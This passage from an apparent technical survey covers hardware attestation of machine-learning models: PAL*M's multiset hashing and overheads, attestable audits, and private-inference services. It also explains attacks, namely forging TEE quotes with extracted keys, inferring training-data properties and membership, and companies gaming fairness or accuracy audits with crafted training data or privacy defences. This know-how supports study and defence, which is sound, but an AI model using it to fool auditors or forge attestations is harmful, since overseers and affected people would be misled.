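5 · 7 · 11 = 385 = 82 mod 101

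Reading them in the order 11, 5, 7 also gives 82. If the bank replaces the second record with one that hashes to 8, the product is 440, which leaves a remainder of 36. If it supplies the first record twice and withholds the second, the product is 5 · 5 · 11 = 275, which leaves 73.

This version still lets the bank, rather than the virtual machine, choose the order of the records. If the records are A, B and C, the bank's disk can return B when the virtual machine requests record 1, A for record 2 and C for record 3. Each record arrives exactly once, so the result is still 82, but the order can affect the finished model, including how fairly it treats different groups.

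PAL\*M prevents this by hashing each record together with the index the virtual machine requested. Let 5, 7 and 11 now be the hashes of (A, 1), (B, 2) and (C, 3). The swap produces (B, 1) and (A, 2) instead, whose hashes are, say, 20 and 31. The product is then 20 · 31 · 11 = 6,820, which leaves a remainder of 53 instead of 82. The virtual machine can still read the records in any order. If it requests records 3, 1 and 2 and receives the right ones, it hashes the same three pairs and still gets 82.

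Anyone can find other numbers that multiply to 82 modulo 101, so the real system uses a prime of 2,048 bits. Its security then depends on discrete logarithms being hard to compute. The paper proves that an attacker who can insert a wrong record without changing the final hash can also find two different collections with the same multiset hash, which should be infeasible. The method works only if the operation reads every record exactly once. For operations that use only part of a dataset, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree.

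A publisher will probably have released an ordinary hash of its dataset, not a multiset hash, so PAL\*M has another operation, *measurement binding*, which computes both hashes from the same data and signs them together. The bank has to do this only once per dataset.

### What the measurements cost

Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead of under 11% for common operations. They calculate most of their percentages by dividing the added time by the total time *with* PAL\*M, which makes large increases look smaller. The table compares running times with and without PAL\*M's measurements when the data stays on disk, though the rows for answers involve no large dataset. Llama here is Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion weights.

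| Operation | Without | With | Increase | Paper's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic of BookCorpus | 332 min | 577 min | 74% | 42.5% |
| Training GPT-2 | 401 min | 425 min | 5.9% | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama | 258 min | 262 min | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Testing Llama on MMLU | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% | 11.2% |
| One answer from Llama | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% | 66.4% |
| Chat of 50 questions with Llama | 227 s | 256 s | 13% | 11.4% |

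BookCorpus is a collection of text from novels, divided here into 74 million records. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The increases for the test and the chat session, both common operations, exceed 11% even by the paper's own measure. The two other language models in the study had smaller increases in chat, of about 4% and 7%.

Hashing a record from disk takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds whatever the operation. This added a lot to the time needed to compute the statistic, which took only 3.75 milliseconds per record, but hardly slowed fine-tuning Llama, which took 311 milliseconds per record. A multiset hash based on elliptic curves reduced the hashing time by 47%, but in the version tested the hashing time depends on the data, so it could reveal something about confidential records.

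When the data was in memory, hashing and signing added only about four seconds to the 339-minute computation of the statistic and about three seconds to training. All the datasets in the study would have fitted in memory, since the largest took up 5.5 gigabytes and the virtual machine had 128. A lender with a few gigabytes of loan records could therefore avoid the slower method.

For single answers, the delay comes from hashing the 15-gigabyte model, which takes about 27 seconds. PAL\*M does this once per session, so the delay is almost the same for one question as for fifty. A service that kept an attested model loaded could presumably spread the delay over many more questions.

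These figures exclude the overhead of the TEE itself, because the baseline already ran under TDX. On NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs, Asad and Grunseid found that a well-configured system runs a language model almost as fast with the protection as without it. PAL\*M's measurements take far less time than cryptographic proofs. They added less than four minutes to Llama's entire fine-tuning run. At 16.8 seconds per step, the zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning would cover thirteen steps in that time.

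The largest model trained from scratch with PAL\*M was GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and the design assumes that a model fits on one GPU. Companies train their leading models on thousands of GPUs. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each machine could attest its own share of the data, since multiplying the multiset hashes of the shares gives the hash of the whole dataset, but they leave the problem of corrupted machines to future work.

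### What the formal verification covers

The group also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol. The attacker in the model controls the hypervisor, disk and network but can't break hashes or signatures. The group tested four versions, with data in memory or on disk and with public or confidential outputs. In all four, the attacker could not learn the signing keys, forge a quote that the verifier would accept, or make the verifier accept an output that the operation had not produced from the measured inputs. The attacker also could not learn confidential outputs.

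The formal model treats the operation as a function that always does what its name implies, so it doesn't cover bugs in the real training script. It also treats the virtual machine and the GPU as a single trusted unit. In the model, training reads the records in order, whereas real training shuffles them. The hand-written proof about the multiset hash covers shuffled reading, but neither proof covers the actual code.

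### From the dataset to an answer

One quote is seldom enough. If another lender learns that a certain model approved an application, it will want to know how accurate the model is and what data it learned from. Laminator and PAL\*M both allow a verifier to connect quotes through the hashes they share. Suppose the bank fine-tunes an existing language model on its loan records and produces five quotes, with the hashes shortened here to two characters:

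| Operation | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Statistic | Loan records 3a | 48% women |
| Preprocessing | Loan records 3a | Prepared records 9c |
| Fine-tuning | Base model 51, prepared records 9c | Bank's model e7 |
| Evaluation | Bank's model e7, test set b2 | 91% accuracy |
| Single answer | Bank's model e7, application 0d | "Approve" |

The lender checks all five signatures and the measurement of the software behind each, then follows the hashes back from the answer. Model e7 gave the answer and scored 91% on test set b2. It was fine-tuned on records 9c, which the bank prepared from records 3a, and 48% of the records in 3a describe women. The lender learns this without seeing the records or the model. To find out whether b2 is a serious test, it needs a certificate from someone it trusts, such as the organisation that publishes the test.

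If the bank had fine-tuned on another dataset, the third quote would contain a different hash and the chain would break there. Even a complete chain can mislead, because the figure of 48% describes the records *before* preprocessing. If the preprocessing program discards incomplete records, and women's are more often incomplete, the model may have been trained on far fewer women's records. The lender should read that program or ask for the statistic of 9c instead. The chain also provides no evidence about the data used to train base model 51, because its developer supplied no quote.

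The hashes must also be of the same kind. If the bank hashed 9c in memory during preprocessing but hashed it from disk during fine-tuning, the two quotes would contain different values for the same data. The lender would then need a sixth quote, for the measurement binding, to connect the two values.

### Audits in which neither side reveals its material

For the evaluation quote, the bank chose and ran the test. An outside auditor would prefer to use questions the bank has never seen, so that the bank can't train its model on them, but the bank doesn't want to give the auditor its model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol for this situation, which can run on a machine that belongs to a third party.

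The TEE starts from a public software image, creates a key pair and issues a quote attesting the public key. The developer and the auditor each check the quote, then the developer encrypts the model and the auditor encrypts the test so that only the TEE can read them. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, in case either side's code is malicious, and releases a single overall result. A public log records a signed statement linking that result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data.

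To pass the audit result on to users, a second TEE then fetches the log entry and continues only if the model it received has the audited hash. Each user gets a quote that links the prompt, the answer, the model and the audit result. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such records after an accident to prove that an audited model was driving.

Their prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no access to a GPU, and ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. By the paper's own prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU ($5.80 against $0.12 per 100,000 tokens). The paper gives the ratio as 21.7, but that figure is for an ordinary processor *without* an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expected a GPU with attestation to reduce the overhead to as little as a factor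 of five. PAL\*M has since done much better. Its measurements made a test of the uncompressed model only 13% slower, on top of the modest overhead of the TEE.

Compression also weakens the audit. The protocol lets a developer have a compressed model audited and then deploy the original, with a quote proving that the compressed model was derived from it. But the two can behave differently: in the prototype's tests, the compressed model answered 51.4% of MMLU questions correctly and the original 58.9%. A user of the original would receive a genuine quote for the compressed model's score.

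Researchers have since adapted the approach to specific uses. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies it to public funding decisions, where applicants may want evidence of how a language model assessed them. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) runs openly available models on an attested processor and H100 GPU so that several parties can ask a model private questions about a shared document.

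### Attestation in commercial AI services

AI companies have begun to offer attestation, mainly to prove that they can't read their customers' data. This is usually called *private inference* or *confidential inference*. According to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, Apple, Google and Meta run such systems in production. Microsoft's version comes closest to attesting a property of the model, because its public policy specifies the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt (the model's standing instructions).

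OpenAI began testing private inference with a small group of customers in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that prompts and answers stay encrypted during processing in what the company calls "attested confidential environments". 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the product as an alpha version with no announced price. It also reports that a companion feature checks content for safety automatically, so staff can complete reviews without seeing the content. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk, Tetali of OpenAI argues that attestation can support such safeguards as well as privacy.

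A customer needs reference values to check these quotes, and a company that supplies them privately could change them whenever it liked. One small company runs a model for users of its journal software and builds the values into the software's open-source releases. As jer and extro (2026) explain in *confidential processing*, the company can't change what the software accepts without visibly publishing a new version. Phala's *Private Inference* service lets the customer's software specify which releases to accept, checks a fresh quote on the customer's side before sending anything, and returns a signed receipt with each response. Cohere plans to publish the software that serves its models so that outside auditors can confirm it doesn't log or leak data, according to Kerner (2026) in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*.

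*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two incidents in November 2026 in which such services failed although the hardware worked correctly. At Phala, an attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE and reached a server running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, the flaw was in the attested software. The program that served the models had a function for updating their weights that could also run arbitrary code, and NEAR had never set the password meant to protect it. A second bug let an attacker reach the function from outside and run malicious code.

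The NEAR AI attack also matters for model attestations, because a measurement covers software only as the machine loaded it. An attacker who later takes over the program that scores a model could make it report a false score, and the hardware would sign the result. Public code helped outsiders look for such flaws. The company teemoon had reviewed every NEAR AI release since July and reported the missing password in August, but it overlooked the other two weaknesses that the attacker used. According to Miller, the only professional audit of this kind of software was a 2025 audit of dstack, a component that Phala and NEAR AI share.

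## Judging what an attestation about a model reveals

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a chatbot on its patients' conversations with doctors, then attests that 12% of those patients have HIV. Even if the hardware works, nobody tampers with the counting program, and no outsider reads the conversations, the verifier learns how common HIV is among the hospital's patients. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) mentions this as a figure a hospital might keep private because of the stigma. Similarly, a company might not want to reveal that most of its customers have low incomes.

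This doesn't break Duddu and colleagues' confidentiality requirement, which only prevents the verifier from learning anything more about the data. Their paper on Laminator says attestation creates no new privacy risks because it puts no extra sensitive data into the enclave. That is true, but the enclave also produces a quote for other people to read.

### Exact values, ranges and yes-or-no answers

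How much the hospital discloses depends on how it words the statement. If it has 2,000 patients, of whom 240 have HIV, it could truthfully attest any of the following:

| Statement | Possible number of patients with HIV |
|---|---|
| The share is exactly 12% | 240 |
| The share is between 10 and 15% | 200 to 300 |
| The share is at least 5% | 100 to 2,000 |

Laminator and PAL\*M sign exact values. Laminator can also break these values down by group, for example into the share of each sex among people with each outcome. This is risky when groups are small. If the bank's loan records include only one woman over 80, and the bank attests that every woman over 80 in its data defaulted, anyone who knows her can work out that she defaulted.

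The two-server protocol gives only a yes or a no, but a verifier may come back with another threshold. If it cuts the remaining range roughly in half each time, six answers place the hospital's share between 12 and 13%:

| Is the share at least … | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 50%? | No | 0 to 50% |
| 25%? | No | 0 to 25% |
| 12%? | Yes | 12 to 25% |
| 18%? | No | 12 to 18% |
| 15%? | No | 12 to 15% |
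| 13%? | No | 12 to 13% |

Seven answers would be enough to determine any share, because 2⁷ = 128 is more than 100. Five more answers after the six in the table would give the exact number of patients.

The hospital can prevent this by attesting only to fixed bands that don't overlap, such as 10 to 15% and 15 to 20%. Every later answer will then repeat the first as long as the data stays the same. If regulators insist on their own thresholds, the hospital has to track what its answers reveal together, as a computer's owner does when several verifiers send different lists of configurations.

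### Two figures that expose one patient

Suppose the hospital attests the exact share of patients with HIV, adds one new patient's conversation and attests again. The first figure is 240 out of 2,000, or 12.00%. The second is 241 out of 2,001 (12.04%) if the new patient has HIV and 240 out of 2,001 (11.99%) if not. Anyone who knows who the new patient is can compare the two figures and tell whether she has HIV, even though each attestation alone gives only a figure for the whole group.

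Rounding to one decimal place would hide her here, since both possible figures become 12.0%, but a single record can sometimes change the rounded figure. *Differential privacy* gives a firmer guarantee by adding enough random noise that one person's record can barely change the probability of any result. For example, the counting program could add noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 10 to the number of HIV patients. The count would be off by ten patients on average, or half a percentage point. Any given figure would be at most e^(1/10) ≈ 1.105 times as likely under one answer about the new patient as under the other, so someone who started at even odds could end up at most 52.5% sure.

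The program has to draw the noise inside the enclave, because the hospital might otherwise pick noise that improves its figure. It should also refuse to draw fresh noise for the same data, because a verifier could average a hundred answers and typically be off by only about one patient.

### What a verifier can do with the weights

A hospital that uses the classifier method gives the verifier its model's weights, and the verifier can then train a new classifier for any threshold, or for a different property, without asking. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that a buyer would receive the weights anyway, and that a regulator is "honest-but-curious", meaning that it follows the protocol but may misuse any information it gets. They then say that the regulator can be trusted not to mount other inference attacks, which is hard to reconcile with that definition. Their two-server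 protocol also gives the verifier the trained model.

Judging by the paper's tests, a verifier that used the same classifier to try to learn more than it was meant to would learn little about census models trained on data that was about half female, but a great deal about those trained on data with a very low or very high proportion of female records.

Language models can leak such proportions through their answers alone. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three open models, each with about seven or eight billion weights, on ChatDoctor, a collection of conversations between patients and doctors. Each training set had 6,500 conversations, with 30, 50 or 70% from women. They trained some models to produce only the doctor's answer and others on the whole conversation.

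One attack requires only access to the chatbot. The attacker supplies three openings of a patient's message, has the model continue each one 2,000 times, and asks GPT-4o whether each imaginary patient is a woman. The share of women among the clear cases is the attacker's estimate of their share in the training data. The other attack requires similar conversations and knowledge of how the developer trained the model. The attacker trains about 35 to 42 models on data with known shares of women and learns how the frequency of words such as "his" and "female" changes with that share.

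The table gives the average error in percentage points. Always guessing 50% would be off by 13.3.

| Base model | Answers only: continuations | Answers only: word frequencies | Whole conversations: continuations | Whole conversations: word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 17.8 | 8.5 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Pythia | 26.8 | 13.1 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3 | 14.5 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 3.9 |

The difference between the two kinds of training makes sense, because patients usually reveal their sex in the question rather than in the doctor's answer. The simple attack was worse than guessing for a model that learned only the answers, but for Llama-3 trained on whole conversations, 500 continuations were enough to bring the error below two points.

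The simple attack also worked on some diagnoses. Conversations about mental disorders made up 5.1% of Llama-3's data, and with 50,000 whole conversations, the attack's estimate was off by 0.6 percentage points on average. Conversations about childbirth made up 10.6%, and the estimate was off by 4.6 points. Huang and colleagues suspect that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to bring up pregnancy and abortion.

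Withholding a chatbot's weights from a regulator does not protect a hospital if the public can already query the chatbot. Handing over the weights matters more if the model is for internal use, because nobody outside the hospital could otherwise query it.

### Finding out whether one person's record was in the data

*Membership inference* means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. For the hospital's chatbot, a correct guess could reveal that someone is a patient there.

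*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model with its base model to infer whether a text was in the training data. When the fine-tuned model predicts the next token correctly, the base model usually gives that token a high probability too, so the comparison reveals little. The attack therefore focuses on the tokens that the fine-tuned model gets wrong. If the fine-tuned model still gives the true token a noticeably higher probability than the base model does, it was probably trained on that text. The attack needs one pass through each model and no training. A verifier with the weights can calculate those probabilities itself, and the base model is often public.

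Other attacks use only the text a model writes. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) gives the model the start of a document and measures how much of the real continuation appears in the model's attempts to continue it. On existing benchmarks, this did about as well as the best attacks with full access to the model, or better. It worked less well on newer OpenAI models such as GPT-4o than on older ones, which suggested that the problem might be shrinking. But *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (September 2026) samples many continuations to estimate how likely each word was, and reports that this text-only attack still works on recent proprietary models.

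This kind of attack therefore does not require the weights either, but having them makes it easier. A verifier with the weights can read the probabilities directly instead of sampling, and no company can count its queries or block its access.

The hospital could avoid handing over the weights by running the verifier's classifier inside a TEE and releasing only the verdict. Duddu and colleagues mention a TEE as one protection against a malicious verifier. But a hospital with a TEE has little reason to use the classifier, because the TEE can count the patients directly.

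### Guessing what a hash conceals

When an output is confidential, PAL\*M shows the verifier only its hash, but anyone with the hash can hash a guess and compare the two. If the bank hides the share of women in its loan records and the share is a whole percentage, there are only 101 possible values. With two decimal places there are 10,001, which a laptop can try almost instantly.

A quote for a single loan decision is just as exposed. It contains a hash of the decision, so a reader can hash "Approve" and "Refuse" and see which one matches. It also contains a hash of the application, and someone who knows everything on the form except the income could try every multiple of €1,000 up to €200,000 in 200 guesses. Each guess has to match the original byte for byte, which is easier when a system writes its results in a standard format, as Laminator does.

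Chantasantitam and colleagues used Tamarin to prove that an attacker can't learn a confidential output. But such a proof normally covers what an attacker can derive from the messages, not whether the attacker can guess the output by trying likely values one by one.

An ordinary hash of the whole loan dataset is much safer, because a guesser would have to get every record right at once. PAL\*M's multiset hash loses this protection when the bank adds a record at the end and attests again. Take the earlier example with the prime 101, in which three records have the combined hash 82. A fourth record that hashes to 13 changes this to

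82 · 13 = 1,066 = 56 mod 101

Anyone who has both values can divide 56 by 82 modulo 101 to get 13, the hash of the new record with its position, and then test guesses about that one borrower. The division isolates the record because of the same property that would let several machines combine their hashes. A 2,048-bit prime doesn't help, because division is easy at any size.

The usual remedy is to hash a long random value together with the data, as the random number r does in a Pedersen commitment. The designs of Laminator and PAL\*M don't include one. (These guessing attacks are deductions from the published designs, not attacks that someone has demonstrated.)

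If the bank added a random value, it would have to use the same value for the same dataset throughout a chain of quotes, because a verifier follows the chain by matching hashes. It would also need a new value for each new version of the dataset. The verifier couldn't recognise a well-known public dataset from its standard hash unless the bank disclosed the random value, but there is no reason to add one to public data.

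### Recording who belongs to a group

To prove that 48% of its borrowers are women, the bank has to know which of them are women. In the United States, Regulation B, the federal fair-lending rule, has long barred lenders from asking applicants their sex or race for most loans other than mortgages. European data-protection law gives special protection to data about race and health, but not sex.

The AI Act's exception for detecting bias comes with conditions, and two of those adopted in 2024 affect attestation. First, the company must not let other parties access the sensitive data. The two-server protocol may violate this condition, because the servers together hold the entire dataset. The company can avoid this risk by counting in an enclave on its own machine or by proving the result in zero knowledge. Second, the company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. After that it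 can't attest anything new about race, so it needs to decide beforehand which statements it will have to prove.

Some researchers infer the missing information instead. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o label each patient's sex from the conversation and discarded the unclear cases, which left 29,791 conversations, 64% of them from women. That figure may be too high for the original data, because a question about pregnancy reveals the patient's sex and so is more likely to be kept than one about a sore throat. If the hospital attested such a figure, it would be describing GPT-4o's labels rather than the patients' actual sex. Such labels don't make sense for some data. Duddu and colleagues left film reviews out of their test of distributional properties because the text recorded no sensitive attributes.

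*Blind Justice*, a 2018 paper by Kilbertus and colleagues, offers a way around the conflict. People supply their sensitive attributes in encrypted form, and a secure computation uses them to check whether a model is fair without revealing them. The same idea would work for counting the women among a bank's borrowers. Each borrower could secret-share their answer between the bank and a regulator, who could then compute the total together without either learning any individual's answer. The count would still depend on borrowers agreeing to answer and telling the truth.

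### When a privacy defence misleads an auditor

A hospital that worries about property inference can change what its model reveals. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) does this with reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. In one version, the model writes 500 texts about imaginary patients at each step. Training rewards the texts about women if too few of the patients are women, and the other texts if too many are. Training stops when the share of women is within three percentage points of a chosen target, which was 50% in this test.

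Before this treatment, the simple attack on models trained on whole conversations was off by 3.5 points on average. The treatment raised the error to 13.6 points, about the same as always guessing 50%, and hardly changed the quality of the medical answers. A variant that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected texts raised it to 17.4.

The protection is incomplete, because the attack based on word frequencies was still off by only 6.9 to 8.2 points. On prompts that the defence had not trained on, the simple attack's error rose from 4.2 points to between 7.6 and 11.7.

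A regulator might audit a model with the same attack, much as Duddu and colleagues adapted property inference for attestation. The defended model would then appear to have balanced training data even if only 30% of the patients were women. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method could "obscure properties that should be transparent", such as demographic bias, but judge that the benefits outweigh this risk.

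Their defence acts on a language model's answers, whereas Duddu and colleagues' classifier reads the first layer of a much smaller network, so the defence may not fool that classifier. But Huang and colleagues also mention a defence by Stock and colleagues that changes the model's weights, guided by a classifier that simulates the attacker. A cheating prover can fool the attestation classifier in almost the same way. A regulator who looks only at the finished model cannot reliably distinguish a company protecting its data from one hiding an imbalance in its data.

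Removing records until the data has the target share avoids this problem, because the proportion the model reveals is then true. But it wastes data. On a set of medical calculations, it reduced accuracy from 37.4% to 34.9%, while the two reinforcement-learning defences kept accuracy at about 37%.

Differential privacy doesn't settle the conflict. Using it in training limits how much any one record can affect the model, which makes membership inference harder. But the difference between training data with 30% women and 70% women involves thousands of records, and Huang and colleagues note that differential privacy gives only limited protection against inferring such proportions. Based on a 2023 study by Suri and colleagues, Duddu and colleagues even expect it to make their classifier more accurate if the verifier knows the privacy settings. They also suggest using it to protect against a verifier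 that secretly tests for a different property, but if it makes proportions easier to infer, it would help that verifier too.

The conflict disappears if the attestation starts from the training data. An enclave, two servers or a zero-knowledge proof can count the women in the dataset regardless of how the company later changes the model's answers. PAL\*M could attest the defence as one more fine-tuning step, so the chain of attestations from the dataset to the public chatbot stays unbroken. The hospital could then prove to its regulator that the count falls within a range, while giving everyone else a model that reveals less.

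### What each method shows, and to whom

Before agreeing to an attestation, a company can check what each party would see. The last column assumes that the company publishes the result and the evidence for it, but not the model.

| Method | The verifier sees | A certifier or other third party sees | The public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads the weights | The weights, and anything it can infer from them | Nothing, because the method needs no certifier | A verdict it can't check |
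| Two servers | A yes or no, and the trained model | Shares that reveal nothing unless the servers pool them | A verdict it can't check |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The proven statement and the training procedure | Nothing, unless a certifier signs the original records | The same as the verifier |
| Laminator and PAL\*M | The attested value, unless it is confidential, and hashes of the data, model and result | The measuring program, but not the data | The same as the verifier, including hashes that it can test guesses against |
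| Attestable Audits | The overall score, and hashes of the model and test | The auditor sees the score, but not the model | A log entry with the score and the hashes |

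## Judging what the verifier must still trust

Suppose another lender is about to buy the bank's loan model. The bank has sent it a full chain of quotes, from the 48% share of women in the loan records to the 91% score on the test set, and every signature and hash is correct. The lender could still be badly wrong about the model. The bank might have forged the quotes or invented some of the records, and it might use a different model for its own customers. Even if everything is genuine, the 91% score may not reliably predict how the model will treat next year's applicants.

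### Who can open the machine

A company that rents a confidential virtual machine wants protection from the cloud provider. When a bank attests a property of its own model, the verifier instead needs protection from the bank, which would gain from a false quote and may own the machine that produces it.

PAL\*M protects against a prover that controls the hypervisor and the disk, but Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks, such as tampering with the memory connection or swapping the GPU. This is a large exclusion, because a bank that owns the server can open the case. They also exclude side channels, such as leaks through timing, for which other researchers have developed defences.

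Three attacks published in the autumn of 2025 showed how much a verifier depends on the security of the enclave. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), Battering RAM and WireTap appeared in September and worked only on processors that use older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail followed in October and worked with DDR5, so it worked against the latest protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. It also requires control of the machine's operating system, which an owner already has.

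The equipment for the attacks costs about $1,000, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, a company that builds on TEEs. *TEE.fail* notes that earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. With WireTap, researchers needed less than 45 minutes to extract a key that let them forge SGX quotes. TEE.fail took about 15 minutes to extract a key for forging TDX quotes. The researchers forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

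*TEE.fail* also shows that an attacker with keys extracted from the processor can pass NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU workloads outside the protected environment. Its attacks worked on the newest version of SEV-SNP, despite a feature that AMD had added to stop earlier software attacks. Together, the attacks cover the hardware that Laminator and PAL\*M use.

A bank with an extracted key can pass the lender's checks without counting or training anything. It can sign the measurement of the published counting program together with the hash of any dataset and the hash of "48% women".

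Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6, but says Intel still considers physical attacks of this kind out of scope. According to the forum post, AMD takes the same position and plans no firmware updates, and Intel can't fix the memory encryption with an update either, so the chips will stay vulnerable for as long as anyone uses them.

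### Putting the machine in someone else's building

If the bank rents the machine from a cloud company, it can't easily attach anything to the memory. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance, and an attacker would need help from several people who might talk. But the lender has to know that the quote came from such a building, and an ordinary TDX quote doesn't include this information. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* compares what the large providers offer:

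| Service | Does the provider vouch for the machine's location? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Google, confidential virtual machines | No | The same firmware, run on a TDX machine in a basement, gives an attestation that looks the same |
| Google Confidential Space | Yes | Runs only packaged programs (containers), not whole virtual machines |
| Microsoft Azure | Yes | The hardware measures a layer of Microsoft's software, which vouches for the customer's system in turn |
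| Amazon Nitro | Yes | No encrypted memory of the Intel or AMD kind, so everything depends on Amazon |

Intel has published a scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsement to fill the gap. An operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor, and the verifier checks the statement alongside the quote. Any hosting company could sign one, not only the three largest. Intel had not yet released the tools when the post appeared, and Google was reportedly working on its own way to tie a quote to its machines.

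The scheme's reset feature would help inspectors. Resetting a processor gives it a new identity and invalidates the old endorsement, so quotes forged under the old identity no longer pass. Without a reset, inspecting the bank's own server gives weak evidence, because a stolen key still works after the thief has removed the equipment. The inspector could find a clean machine and learn little about last month's quotes. It would be better to inspect the machine, reset it and seal the case, and only then endorse it.

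Outside custody also leaves the lender relying on the cloud company. In an attack called BadAML, which needs no physical access, the host gives a virtual machine a false description of its hardware at start-up. Code in that description can then read and change protected memory. TDX can measure these descriptions, but the post reports that Google doesn't publish signed reference values for them. The cloud company is still a better custodian than the bank, because it has little reason to falsify the bank's loan statistics and much to lose if anyone finds out.

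### Who vouches for the data and the test

Even if the hardware is sound, the hash 3a only identifies the bank's loan records. It doesn't show that they are loan records, or that the people in them exist. In 2004 property attestation shifted trust from configurations to certifiers, and the same happens here. Chantasantitam and colleagues include a "trusted authority" in their protocol, which gives the verifier reference values. Their examples are Intel and NVIDIA, which can vouch for chips, but the lender needs someone else to vouch for the data.

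Whoever created a record is usually in the best position to sign it. For example, a credit bureau could sign loan records, and a laboratory could sign HIV test results. Signatures stop a bank from adding imaginary borrowers, but the signed records may still contain errors.

Consent is harder to verify because no program can tell from a loan record whether the borrower agreed to let the bank train a model on it. Borrowers could sign their consent digitally, and an enclave could count the valid signatures, but this doesn't help with records that the bank collected years ago. For those, an auditor or a data-protection authority would have to examine the forms that borrowers signed and then sign the dataset's hash. If a borrower later withdraws consent, the certificate for 3a is out of date, much like a certificate for a kernel with a newly discovered flaw. The bank then has to remove the record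 and may have to train the model again, whereas it could fix the kernel with a patch.

The publisher of a test can sign its hash, which proves that the bank used a genuine copy. But a publisher is a poor judge of whether its own test is good. A professional body or a public institute could review the test and issue a certificate. The certificate has to state what the test is suitable for, since a test, like training data, may suit lenders in one country but not in another.

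None of these certifiers would be neutral if the bank could choose among them, because a bank that pays for the review can try several reviewers and show only the most favorable review. IBM's 2004 design addressed this by having the verifier name the certifiers it would accept. A lender could do the same before the bank commissions a review.

### Correct calculations on misleading data

A company can also mislead a verifier with genuine records. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* considers a company that publishes a sample of its decisions to prove its fairness. For example, the bank whose model approves 60% of men and 52% of women could start with 1,000 decisions about each group and pick 500 from each, including 280 approvals. Both groups would then have an approval rate of 56% in the sample. Every decision in the sample would be real, and an enclave that calculated the difference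 between the two rates would correctly sign a result of zero.

In *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2019), the auditor can compare the sample with what she knows about the population, such as its distribution of ages or postcodes, so a cheat has to choose a sample that looks representative as well as fair. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies several ways to alter an audit dataset until it meets a fairness measure, along with statistical tests to detect the changes. A simpler precaution is for the bank to commit to its complete list of decisions and then let the auditor pick entries at random.

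Even if the auditor supplies the test, the company may know it in advance. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance company that saves money by denying claims. An auditor demands a zero-knowledge proof that the company's model is accurate on a set of test claims. The company sees those claims before it commits to a model, and it builds its training data around them.

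Say the test has 1,000 claims, each described by ten numbers. The company puts all 1,000 in its training data with the right decisions. For each claim, it adds 20 invented neighbours, each with one of the ten numbers slightly higher or lower, and labels them all "deny". A decision tree trained in the usual way on these 21,000 records gets every test claim right. Luck and colleagues prove that it will approve a claim only if all ten of its numbers are very close to those of some claim in the test, so it denies nearly all claims outside the test.

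A proof of training doesn't catch this, because the company did train the model on the data it committed to. In the experiments, models passed an audit with over 99% accuracy but scored below 30% on new data of the same kind. The attack still worked when the company knew only a small part of the test.

A similar trick defeats a proof of fairness. The company assigns random decisions to the test records, so both groups do equally well, and trains the model to decide all other cases by group. Differential privacy fails for a different reason: its guarantee covers one record, and the company can enter the same person many times. In the earlier example of the hospital's HIV count, someone who started at even odds about a new patient could become at most 52.5% sure. If the hospital entered her ten times, that person could become 73% sure, even though the hospital added exactly the noise it claimed.

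Checking that training data resembles the test data may not reveal that it was forged. Luck and colleagues prove that a company can pass a common statistical test of this kind by adding more copies of the test records, which does not weaken the attack.

A review of nine published auditing schemes found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six are vulnerable as designed. The papers describing the other three don't give enough detail to be sure, but they suggest using public test data, which would make the schemes vulnerable. The cryptography in all nine may be sound, but the proofs establish a fact about one dataset, and the auditor wanted to know about the population.

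The remedy is for the company to commit to its model before the auditor draws the test data, much as in Liang and colleagues' system. The test data is then independent of the model and its training data. Luck and colleagues prove that a model that passes such an audit has the property in general, up to a small error. By a standard statistical bound, about 4,600 fresh claims are enough to measure accuracy to within two percentage points of the true accuracy, with 95% confidence.

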